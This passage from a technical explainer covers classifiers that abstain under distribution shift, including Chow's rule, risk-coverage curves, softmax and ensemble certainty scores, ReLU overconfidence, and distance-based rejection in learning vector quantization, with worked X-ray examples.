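# Selective prediction and reject options for classifiers under distribution shift

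## The parts of a classifier that can abstain

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Ordinary classifiers return a label for every input, even when the label is little better than a guess. A classifier with a reject option can return no label, and the input then usually goes to a human expert. C. K. Chow was studying the idea in 1957. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), attributes the renewed interest to the growing number of applications, some of them in areas such as medical diagnosis where a wrong answer can do serious harm. The subject is also called abstention, selective prediction or selective classification.

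A hospital might use a classifier to read chest X-rays, with a certainty threshold of 0.90. If the classifier labels an image "pneumonia" with a score of 0.97, the label goes into the patient's record. If it gives another image the same label with a score of 0.58, the image goes to a doctor. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) uses a similar medical case as motivation, in which doctors save time on the easy patients and the software makes fewer mistakes because it skips the hard ones.

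A system that can abstain has three parts: a classifier, which predicts the label; a certainty score, which should be higher when the label is more likely to be right; and a threshold, which is the lowest score at which the label is accepted. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) defines a reject option as the score and threshold together. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) adopts a definition of a selective classifier that covers the whole system, a classifier paired with a rule that accepts or rejects each of its predictions.

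### Where the score and the threshold come from

Much of the recent work concerns neural networks. A network transforms an input layer by layer, and the second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers called the feature vector. The last layer turns the feature vector into one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

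There are several ways to score a classifier's certainty. Softmax confidence is the largest probability, here 0.844. The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits, here 2. Other scores are distances, such as the distance from the input to stored examples of each class, or from the input's feature vector to those of the training data.

For rejection, a score only has to put predictions in the right order, as Geifman and El-Yaniv point out, so it does not have to be a probability. If the hospital squared all its scores and lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.81, it would accept exactly the same X-rays as before. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make the general point that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the accepted set unchanged at each level of acceptance, even if the rescaled scores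 match real frequencies much better.

The threshold usually comes from a calibration set, which is labelled data kept apart from training. In the procedure Liang and colleagues describe, one runs the classifier on the calibration set, records each prediction's score and whether it was right, picks the threshold that meets a target (such as a maximum error rate or a minimum share of inputs answered), and deploys the system with that threshold fixed. This is different from "calibration" on its own, which usually means adjusting scores until they behave like true probabilities.

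### Coverage, selective risk and the area under the curve

Two quantities describe a selective classifier at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score tends to be higher for correct answers, lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot one for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network's error rate was about 29% when it answered on every image and about 6% when it answered only on the half with the highest softmax confidence.

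Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, sorted from most to least certain, and the ones at ranks 6, 9 and 10 are wrong. Each step down in the threshold admits one more prediction. The last column gives the risk for a perfect ordering, in which the same three errors rank last.

| Coverage | Prediction just admitted | Errors so far | Selective risk | Selective risk, perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
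| 10% to 50% | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | wrong | 1 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 0 |
| 70% | correct | 1 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 0 |
| 80% | correct | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 90% | wrong | 2 | 2/9 = 0.222 | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 100% | wrong | 3 | 3/10 = 0.300 | 3/10 = 0.300 |

Rejecting more predictions does not always reduce risk. Tightening the threshold here from 80% coverage to 60% rejects two correct predictions and raises the risk from 0.125 to 0.167. The same can happen with real networks. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) show that the selective risk of EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate image classifier, never drops below 5% under softmax confidence and rises again as coverage gets low.

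The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve as one number, and lower is better. On a finite test set, it is the mean of the selective risks at every step. The ten risks in the example sum to 0.957, so the AURC is about 0.096. The perfect ordering gives 0.065. No ordering can bring the AURC to zero, because full coverage includes all three errors.

That floor makes raw AURC hard to compare between classifiers. On a large test set, an AURC of 0.05 is roughly the best that any score could achieve for a classifier that errs 30% of the time, while for one that errs 5% of the time it is what a random ordering would give. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the perfect-ordering value, which leaves an excess AURC of 0.031 in the example. Cattelan and Silva go a step further and divide the excess by the excess of a random ordering. A random ordering has, on average, the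 classifier's overall error rate at every coverage, so its AURC is 0.30 here:

normalised AURC = (0.096 − 0.065) / (0.30 − 0.065) ≈ 0.13

On this scale, 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one. A single number doesn't show where along the curve a score does well, and two curves with similar areas may cross.

Some papers plot accuracy instead of risk. The accuracy-reject curve that Fischer and Wollstadt use as their baseline plots accuracy against the share of inputs accepted or rejected. Accuracy among accepted inputs is one minus selective risk, and the rejection rate is one minus coverage, so the information is identical. The point at 60% coverage and a risk of 1/6 becomes 40% rejected and an accuracy of 5/6. The error-reject curve in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) is another version of the same plot.

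### The ordering and the operating point

The score determines the whole risk-coverage curve, and the threshold selects one point on it. Either can fail when the deployment data differ from the data used to build the system.

Suppose the ten predictions have scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.84, 0.80, 0.71, 0.62 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.88 accepts the first five and makes no errors. If every score moves halfway towards 1 on new data, with the order and the errors unchanged, the scores at ranks 6 and 7 become 0.92 and 0.90. The same threshold then accepts seven predictions, one of them wrong. Selective risk rises from zero to 14%, but the AURC stays the same. Raising the threshold to 0.94 would accept only the first five again and return selective risk to zero.

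Suppose instead that the scores stay the same and the errors fall at ranks 1, 6 and 9. The threshold of 0.88 still accepts five predictions, so coverage looks normal, but one in five is wrong. No other threshold gives a lower error rate, because any threshold that accepts predictions includes the top-ranked one, which is an error. The AURC rises to 0.38, worse than a random ordering. Fixing this requires a different score or a different classifier.

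An AURC measured on shifted data therefore does not show whether an old threshold still holds. In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) tested ranking and fixed thresholds separately for systems that answer questions about images. They chose thresholds on 3,695 held-out answers from one model and applied them unchanged to answers from a different model, OpenAI's o3, on five other datasets. At the threshold chosen for a setting where the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one, their score let through errors at a rate of 2.0% on one dataset and 16.9% on another, which consists of photographs taken by blind people. Although the score ranked answers better than its rivals on most of the datasets, they concluded that the fixed-threshold results did not establish control of the error rate on new data.

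Distribution shift also worsens the accuracy-coverage curve itself. As Rabanser and Papernot applied more severe artificial corruptions to test photographs, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ordering of the predictions would allow.

### Two reasons to reject

In ambiguity rejection, a classifier abstains because two or more classes are plausible, for example when an X-ray shows a faint shadow that could be early pneumonia or nothing. Hendrickx and colleagues trace this ambiguity to two causes. The classes may overlap, so that the same measurements occur with both labels, perhaps because a decisive measurement is missing. The model may also be too simple for the true boundary, such as a straight line when the true boundary is curved. More training data of the same kind does not fix either problem.

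Novelty rejection means abstaining because the input is unlike the training data. For example, a classifier trained only on images of adult chests might receive a child's, or a broken detector might produce streaks in the image. Hendrickx and colleagues also list inputs designed to fool the classifier and gradual drift in the data. A prediction on a novel input may happen to be right, but nothing in the training data supports it.

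A score that works for ambiguity rejection may be useless for novelty rejection, and vice versa. Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so softmax confidence describes how those classes compare with one another. An image of a knee can produce one large logit and several small ones, which gives high softmax confidence even though no chest label applies. Distance to the training data has the opposite weakness, because an X-ray in the middle of the overlap between two classes is close to many training examples but still ambiguous. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate rejector that filters inputs before the classifier, without access to the classifier's output, typically serves only for novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection generally needs information from the classifier.

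### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Three kinds recur in the literature on rejection. In the usual notation, x is the input, y is its correct label, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input.

Under covariate shift, the frequency or appearance of inputs, p(x), changes while the right label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Blurred cameras and more fog than the designers expected have a similar effect. The classifier may do badly on inputs for which it had few training examples, because it only approximates the true rule. Cattelan and Silva found that moderate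 image corruption reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image network, from 80.8% to 58.9%. To get back to 80.8% by rejecting on softmax confidence, the network could answer on only 52% of the corrupted images, even with a threshold fitted to those images.

Under class-frequency shift, the proportions of the classes, p(y), change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January it is predicting pneumonia in 5% of patients. Suppose some feature of the X-ray is 100 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the rest. A patient with that feature has a 9% chance of pneumonia at a prevalence of 0.1%, and an 84% chance at 5%. The network still gives the same X-ray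 the same score, so a score that was an accurate probability at the training prevalence is far too low in January.

New-class shift is the arrival of inputs from classes absent from training, such as a lung disease first recorded after the hospital collected its images. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) calls this semantic shift and defines it as the appearance of classes that had probability zero in the training data. Every label the classifier can return is then wrong, as Liang and colleagues observe, and abstaining is the only correct response. A hospital could face all three shifts in one winter, with portable scanners that give grainier images, an epidemic, and an unfamiliar virus.

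Papers use the term "label shift" for different things. Lipton and colleagues use it for a change in class frequencies, and *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024) lists "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for this. Liang and colleagues call an input "label-shifted" if its true class was absent from training, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses "semantic (label) shift" for the appearance of new classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) classes new classes as semantic shift and uses "label shift" for the effects of handling the data, including reweighted classes and mislabelling.

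The correction that Lipton and colleagues propose estimates the new class proportions from unlabelled data and assumes that every class present in use also occurred in training. Their guarantees for "label shift" therefore exclude the inputs that Liang and colleagues call label-shifted. Even where the correction applies, it can leave coverage low. In a test on user requests in *Available Guardrails* (2026), raising the share of out-of-scope requests to 30% reduced the precision of an unchanged acceptance rule to 0.753. Reweighting with the exact new proportions brought precision back to 0.935, at a coverage of 0.455.

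## Rejecting by probability

The oldest rejection rule rejects an input when the probability that its predicted label is correct falls below a threshold. Chow (1957) treated machine character recognition as a statistical inference problem, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the best expected result. The resulting rule is now called Chow's rule, and most later scores are attempts to approximate it.

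### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a rejection costs c and a correct label costs nothing. For an input x, let p(x) be the probability of its most likely class. Returning that class costs 1 − p(x) on average, and any less likely class would cost more. Rejecting costs c. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as rejecting when 1 − p(x) ≤ c, or equivalently when

p(x) ≥ 1 − c

Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and sending an X-ray to a doctor has a loss of 0.2. Then c is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. If an X-ray has a 93% chance of pneumonia, answering "pneumonia" has an expected loss of 0.07, which is below 0.20, so the classifier answers. At 70%, the expected loss would be 0.30, so the image goes to the doctor. With two classes, the classifier answers "pneumonia" when the probability of pneumonia is at least 0.8, answers "no pneumonia" when it is at most 0.2, and rejects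 in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since only the range matters. If c is 0.5 or more, rejecting never lowers the expected loss with two classes, because the likelier class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

The same comparison works when some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) replaces 1 − p(x) with the conditional risk, the expected cost of a label given the input. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed pneumonia costs 5 and a rejection still costs 0.2, then for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia, "no pneumonia" has an expected cost of 0.5 and "pneumonia" one of 0.9. Both are higher than 0.2, so the system should reject, even though "no pneumonia" is 90% likely to be right.

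### Why no other rule has a better trade-off

Take a hospital whose X-rays fall into four groups, and suppose that it knows the true probabilities.

| Share of X-rays | Probability of the likelier class | Errors if answered, as a share of all X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.50% |
| 25% | 0.90 | 2.50% |
| 15% | 0.75 | 3.75% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 4.50% |

Classifying every X-ray gives an error rate of 11.25%, or an average loss of 0.1125 per X-ray. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule classifies the first two groups and rejects the rest. Coverage is 75%, selective risk is 4% (errors on 3% of all X-rays, divided by 75% coverage), and the average loss is 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.08. Accepting the third group as well would raise the loss to 0.0875, and accepting only the first would raise it to 0.105.

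Suppose another rule has the same 75% coverage but rejects some X-rays from the 0.90 group and accepts equally many from the 0.75 group. Accepting one of those 0.90 X-rays in place of a 0.75 one leaves coverage unchanged and removes 0.15 expected errors. Repeating such swaps until every accepted input has a p(x) at least as high as every rejected one gives a threshold on p(x), so no rule can have a lower risk than the threshold rule at the same coverage. If many inputs tie at the threshold, the system may have to accept a random subset of them to hit an exact coverage.

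A hospital may be unable to say how bad a rejection is compared with an error. It could instead fix a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize the error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that the solutions to both problems have the same form as Chow's rule, which accepts inputs whose conditional risk is low. Their result extends to any fixed classifier, however poor, provided the score ranks inputs by the probability that this classifier is right. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives the same ordering from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best test between two hypotheses. Its ideal score is the density of x among inputs the classifier gets right, divided by the density of x among inputs it gets wrong. This ratio rises exactly when the probability of a correct label rises.

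In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow added that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. In the table, the first two columns determine the third, so no labelled X-rays are needed. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) uses Chow's relation to show that rejection has diminishing returns. For example, sending the 0.55 group to a doctor removes 0.45 errors per rejected X-ray, compared with 0.25 for the 0.75 group and 0.10 for the 0.90 group.

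Even this optimum falls short of a perfect ordering. The classifier in the table is right on 88.75% of X-rays, so a perfect ordering would make no errors at 75% coverage, while Chow's rule has a selective risk of 4%. Nothing in the images distinguishes the errors within a group, so no score computed from the images can close that gap. Rabanser and Papernot call this part of the gap Bayes noise, one of five terms in their upper bound on the distance between a real selective classifier and a perfect ordering. The other four cover a model too limited to match the true probabilities, a score that ranks predictions wrongly, the randomness of a finite test set, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and distribution shift. A better score can directly reduce only the ranking term.

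### Using estimated probabilities

Nobody knows the true probabilities outside constructed examples, so the plug-in rule replaces them with a model's estimates and keeps the threshold at 1 − c. In 2006, Herbei and Wegkamp analysed such rules for two classes and found that the problem's difficulty depends on how the true probability behaves near the two thresholds, c and 1 − c.

Most estimation errors do no harm because they don't change the decision. If the true probability is 0.97 and the estimate is 0.90, both are above the threshold of 0.8, so the system answers either way. If the true probability is 0.82 and the estimate is 0.78, the system rejects, with a loss of 0.20, when answering would have had an expected loss of 0.18. A wrong decision increases the expected loss by the distance between the true probability and the threshold, here 0.02. So when every estimate is within 0.05 of the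 true probability, the rule can go wrong only on inputs with a true probability between 0.75 and 0.85, and each mistake adds at most 0.05. If a tenth of the X-rays lie in that range, mistakes add at most 0.005 per X-ray on average. Large errors can do more harm. If the estimate is 0.95 and the true probability is 0.60, the system answers with an expected loss of 0.40, twice the loss from rejecting.

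Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, object that the theory behind plug-in rules assumes consistent probability estimates, which many classifiers don't provide, and known, constant costs, which a system that keeps learning in use may not have. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose Chow's threshold is 0.8, and a model overstates the probability by 0.1 when it predicts pneumonia but gives the correct probability when it predicts no pneumonia. No single threshold would reproduce the decisions Chow's rule would make with the true probabilities, but thresholds of 0.9 for pneumonia and 0.8 for no pneumonia would.

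A change in class frequencies after training can produce errors of this kind.

### Probability scores from neural networks

A neural network with a softmax output already supplies estimates to plug in. The largest of them, called softmax confidence, had been part of neural-network folklore for years, according to Geifman and El-Yaniv. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested how well it separates correct predictions from wrong ones. They measured AUROC, here the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random wrong one. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 50%. Softmax confidence reached 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, and 87% on CIFAR-100.

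The same scores were poor estimates of the probability of being correct. The average softmax confidence of wrong predictions was 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. With an average of 86%, at least three in ten of the MNIST errors must have scored above 0.8, so Chow's threshold for c = 0.2 would have accepted them. A threshold fitted to labelled data could have used the scores' good ordering without relying on their inflated values.

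The main alternatives use more of the network's output, or more than one output.

| Score | What it computes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | The largest class probability | One pass through one network |
| Entropy | How widely the probability is spread over all classes | One pass through one network |
| Ensemble average | Softmax confidence or entropy after averaging the probabilities of several networks | Training and running every network |
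| Dropout variance | How much the predicted class's probability varies when random units are switched off | One training run, many passes per input |
| Mutual information | The entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies | The same as the ensemble or dropout passes it draws on |

Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the classes, and the system rejects when it is high. It gives the same ordering as softmax confidence when there are two classes, but the two can disagree when there are more. A prediction with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 has an entropy of 0.67 (using natural logarithms). One with 0.65 on the top class and 0.05 on each of seven others has an entropy of 1.33, so it would be rejected first, although by these probabilities it is more likely to be right. If all errors are equally bad, Chow's argument supports using softmax confidence. In practice the difference may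 be small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score closely related to entropy, and its results were highly correlated with those of softmax confidence.

A single network's probabilities also depend partly on accidents of its training, and averaging several predictions reduces this effect. An ensemble usually consists of networks trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by using a single network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and the method continues to do this at prediction time, running the same input through the network many times and comparing the outputs.

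Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, set out the ways to summarise such a collection of outputs, and the choice among them matters for rejection. Suppose two networks both give an X-ray probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. For another X-ray, one network gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, with an entropy of 0.69, but mutual information is 0 for the first X-ray and 0.37 for the second because it measures only the disagreement between the networks. That may help with novelty rejection, since networks can disagree about inputs unlike their training data. Using mutual information alone for ambiguity rejection would be a serious mistake, because the first X-ray gets the best possible score even though both networks give its two classes equal probability.

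The extra computation does not always improve results. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared softmax confidence with dropout variance and found nearly identical risk-coverage curves on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, softmax confidence had an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, while dropout variance had one of more than 20%. Full ensembles have done better. Rabanser and Papernot found that scores which combine several models, or use richer features, brought the ordering of predictions closer to perfect than recalibrating a single network's probabilities did.

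### Calibration and ordering

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct labels, so that 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 are right. A score can be calibrated without ordering predictions well, and vice versa.

Suppose a classifier is right on seven inputs out of ten. If it gives every prediction a score of 0.70, the scores are perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the predictions are correct. But they are useless for rejection, because any threshold accepts either every prediction or none. If the seven correct predictions instead score 0.52 and the three wrong ones 0.51, calibration is very poor, because predictions scored 0.52 are always right and those scored 0.51 are always wrong. However, every correct prediction now ranks above every wrong one, so a threshold of 0.515 gives 70% coverage with no errors.

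*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) therefore separates calibration from failure detection, for which it requires only the classifier's accuracy and the ranking of its scores. Calibration matters if the threshold is derived from costs. In the second case, Chow's threshold of 0.8 would reject all ten predictions, even though their scores rank them perfectly.

True probabilities give the best possible ordering, but calibrated ones may give no ordering at all, because calibration only constrains averages. Heng and Soh prove that softmax confidence is an optimal score if it equals the chance of a correct label *at each input*. The constant score of 0.70 equals the average of that chance over all ten inputs, but doesn't match it at any single input.

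The most common fix for overconfident networks is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. This can change how predictions rank by confidence only when there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot found that it improved calibration without much improving the ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a longer treatment of the same experiments, reports that the ranking error shrank only with calibrators that could reorder predictions, for example by also using the feature vector.

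*Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) also starts from the observation that two predictions with equal calibrated confidence can differ in their risk of being wrong. It estimates this remaining risk separately and uses it to rank the predictions, which can be done without changing the class probabilities.

### High confidence far from the training data

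Novelty rejection needs a score that falls as inputs become less like the training data, but softmax confidence can rise instead. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

As long as the same units stay switched on, such a network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, every logit is a straight line in α. The logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. Suppose the logits of two classes are 2α + 1 and 1.5α + 3. At α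 = 4 they are equal and the confidence is 0.50. At α = 10 they are 21 and 18, with a confidence of 0.95, and at α = 20 they are 41 and 33, with a confidence of 0.9997. This can happen even if no training data lie near these points.

The theorem holds for almost every starting point, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Hein and colleagues note that a reject threshold doesn't help, because the confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, because dividing the logits by a constant only increases the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence. Hein and colleagues contrast this behaviour with that of radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on training points. Far from all these points, every logit is close to zero, so the probabilities are close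 to equal.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. It is also little help in predicting a classifier's confidence on X-rays of a new lung disease if their brightness and contrast are ordinary. Strange images can still easily produce high confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. The digits usually scored higher, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%, so a well-chosen threshold would have caught much of the noise. Confidence was less useful for detecting a subtler change. With a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for telling newspaper words from words in blogs was only 61%, and the average confidence on the blogs was 93%.

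Where inputs have no fixed range, predictions can reach the theorem's limit close to the observed data. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to a network that takes a brain scan and a time, and shows that the result holds even when only some of the inputs, such as the time, increase. On synthetic and real data, predictions had already reached their limiting distribution a few years beyond the observed time points. The problem may not be confined to ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that its output diverged in both directions, although a single GELU unit flattens out in one.

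Averaging over networks does not reliably solve this problem. Ulmer and Cinà proved that, under mild conditions, the certainty of a ReLU classifier approaches a fixed level as a single feature grows. The result holds for certainty measured by entropy, variance or mutual information, and also applies to ensembles and methods that sample a network's weights. Each network's prediction approaches a fixed value, so their average does too. That level may be low enough to trigger rejection if the networks disagree, but if they agree it won't be, and increasing the feature further won't change that.

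Later work has tried to fix the problem by changing the training, the architecture or the treatment of the last layer. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, and on the most confidently classified image they could find near each one. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image sets, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one layer normalisation step, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, keeps the expected output bounded at any distance from the data. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, and bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 8 between the logits gives a probability of 0.9997.

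Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the fixed weights of the last layer with a Gaussian distribution around them. For two classes, this divides the logit by a term that grows with the uncertainty about the weights:

z = μφ / √(1 + (π/8) σ²φ²)

This is the version for a single feature φ, where μ is the mean of its weight and σ² is the variance. Far from the data, φ is large, and the numerator and denominator of the fraction grow at the same rate. With μ = 2, confidence levels off at 0.96 when σ² = 1 and at 0.83 when σ² = 4, whereas the ordinary network's confidence would go to 1. The method works on a trained network and doesn't change its decision boundary. But 0.83 is still above Chow's threshold for c = 0.2, so the classifier can still accept inputs far from the data, and raising the variance to lower this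 limit also reduces confidence on ordinary inputs.

The ceiling exists because the variance of the logit grows with the square of the distance, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the logit itself. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. Far from the data, the fraction then shrinks towards zero and the class probabilities become equal, while predictions near the data stay as good as before. This extension, too, can be added to a Bayesian network after training, with little extra computation.

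## Rejecting by distance in prototype classifiers

Probability scores can stay high for inputs far from all the training data. A prototype classifier stores a few labelled points, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the nearest one. It therefore already computes distances, which should change when an input is unfamiliar. How well distance works as a certainty score depends on which distances the score compares. The most obvious choice, the distance to the nearest prototype, has done badly in tests.

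### Learning vector quantization

The simplest prototype classifier stores every training example. Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen proposed in the 1980s, uses a small, fixed number of prototypes, often one per class, and moves them during training. *Rejection and Online Learning with Prototype-based Classifiers in Adaptive Metrical Spaces* (Fischer, 2016) gives interpretability as a main reason to use such models. A prototype has the same form as an input, so a doctor can read a prototype for "pneumonia" as a list of the same measurements that are in a patient's record.

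Early LVQ rules pulled the nearest prototype of the correct class towards a training example and pushed the nearest prototype of a wrong class away. In the variant LVQ2.1, each prototype moved by the same fraction of its own distance from the example. The wrong prototype is usually further away, so the push was usually stronger than the pull and the prototypes drifted apart. Sato and Yamada (1995), in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, traced the problem to this rule and derived a new one from a cost function. For a training example x, let d+ be the squared distance to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d− the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Generalized LVQ (GLVQ) minimises the sum of f(μ(x)) over the training examples, where f is an increasing function, such as a sigmoid, and

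μ(x) = (d+ − d−) / (d+ + d−)

The value of μ lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative exactly when the nearest prototype has the right label. Suppose an example is 1 unit from its own class's prototype and 3 units from the other, so the squared distances d+ and d− are 1 and 9. Gradient descent on the cost pulls the correct prototype toward the example in proportion to d− times its distance, 9 × 1 = 9, and pushes the other away in proportion to d+ times its distance, 1 × 3 = 3. LVQ2.1 would give a pull of 1 and a push of 3. On 6,500 printed Chinese characters from 500 classes, GLVQ had an error rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.11% for LVQ2.1.

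*A review of learning vector quantization classifiers* (2015) links the fraction's numerator to the hypothesis margin, roughly how far the prototypes can move before the example's predicted label changes. Learning theory connects larger margins with fewer errors on new data.

Plain squared distance treats all measurements as equally important. Biehl, Hammer and Schneider, in *Matrix Learning in Learning Vector Quantization*, proposed learning the distance measure along with the prototypes. In the version called generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ), the distance is

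d(w, x) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w)

where w is a prototype and Λ is a matrix that training adjusts. Its diagonal entries weight the individual measurements and the other entries weight pairs of them. A measurement that doesn't help to separate the classes can end up with almost no weight.

None of these models produces a probability. Seo and Obermayer (2003), in *Soft Learning Vector Quantization*, derived probabilistic versions by treating each prototype as the centre of a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of data. In robust soft LVQ (RSLVQ), training moves the prototypes so as to maximise the probability of the correct labels given the inputs. If the Gaussians have equal weight and the same variance σ², the probability of class y is

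p(y|x) = (sum of exp(−d/2σ²) over the prototypes of class y) / (the same sum over all prototypes)

### Four certainty scores

The true class of an input is unknown when the classifier is in use, so from here on d+ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype overall, w+, whose label the classifier predicts. The squared distance to w−, the nearest prototype with a different label, is d−.

One possible score is −d+, which is low for inputs far from every prototype. It ignores the competing class altogether.

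Another is the distance to the decision boundary, the surface on which the label changes:

boundary distance = |d+ − d−| / (2‖w+ − w−‖)

With two classes and one prototype per class, this formula gives the exact distance from the input to the boundary. If a class has several prototypes, w+ and w− may not form the nearest part of the boundary, so the formula is only approximate. Fischer found that the approximation gave good results with less computation than the exact distance. The published versions of the formula square the norm in the denominator, which divides the true distance by the distance between the prototypes. This can change how inputs rank by distance when there are more than two prototypes, but not when there are only two.

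Relative similarity, or RelSim, reverses the sign of the quantity in the GLVQ cost:

RelSim = (d− − d+) / (d− + d+)

RelSim is 0 on the boundary and 1 at a prototype, and it depends only on the ratio of the two distances. A RelSim of 0.80 means that d− is nine times d+, and 0.20 means that it is one and a half times d+. Sato and Yamada had already suggested rejecting on this quantity. In their character test, rejecting inputs with a RelSim of 0.02 or less would have removed every error while rejecting 0.08% of the characters, or about five. They calculated this on the same characters they had used to measure the error rate, so it is a best case.

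The last score is RSLVQ's probability for its most likely class, the counterpart of softmax confidence. Fischer and colleagues warn that this probability may be inaccurate because RSLVQ is trained to predict labels, not to model how the inputs are distributed.

### Where the scores disagree

Suppose a hospital reduces each X-ray to two measurements. The prototype for "no pneumonia" is at (0, 0), the one for "pneumonia" is at (4, 0), and each class has unit variance. The decision boundary is the vertical line halfway between the prototypes. The classifier labels all four inputs below "no pneumonia".

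| Input | d+ | d− | Boundary distance | RelSim | RSLVQ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| (1.8, 0) | 3.24 | 4.84 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| (−20, 0) | 400 | 576 | 22 | 0.18 | about 1 |
| (1, 10) | 101 | 109 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

The input (1, 0) is an ordinary case and (1.8, 0) is an ambiguous one. The other two inputs are far from both prototypes, as could happen if a detector failed.

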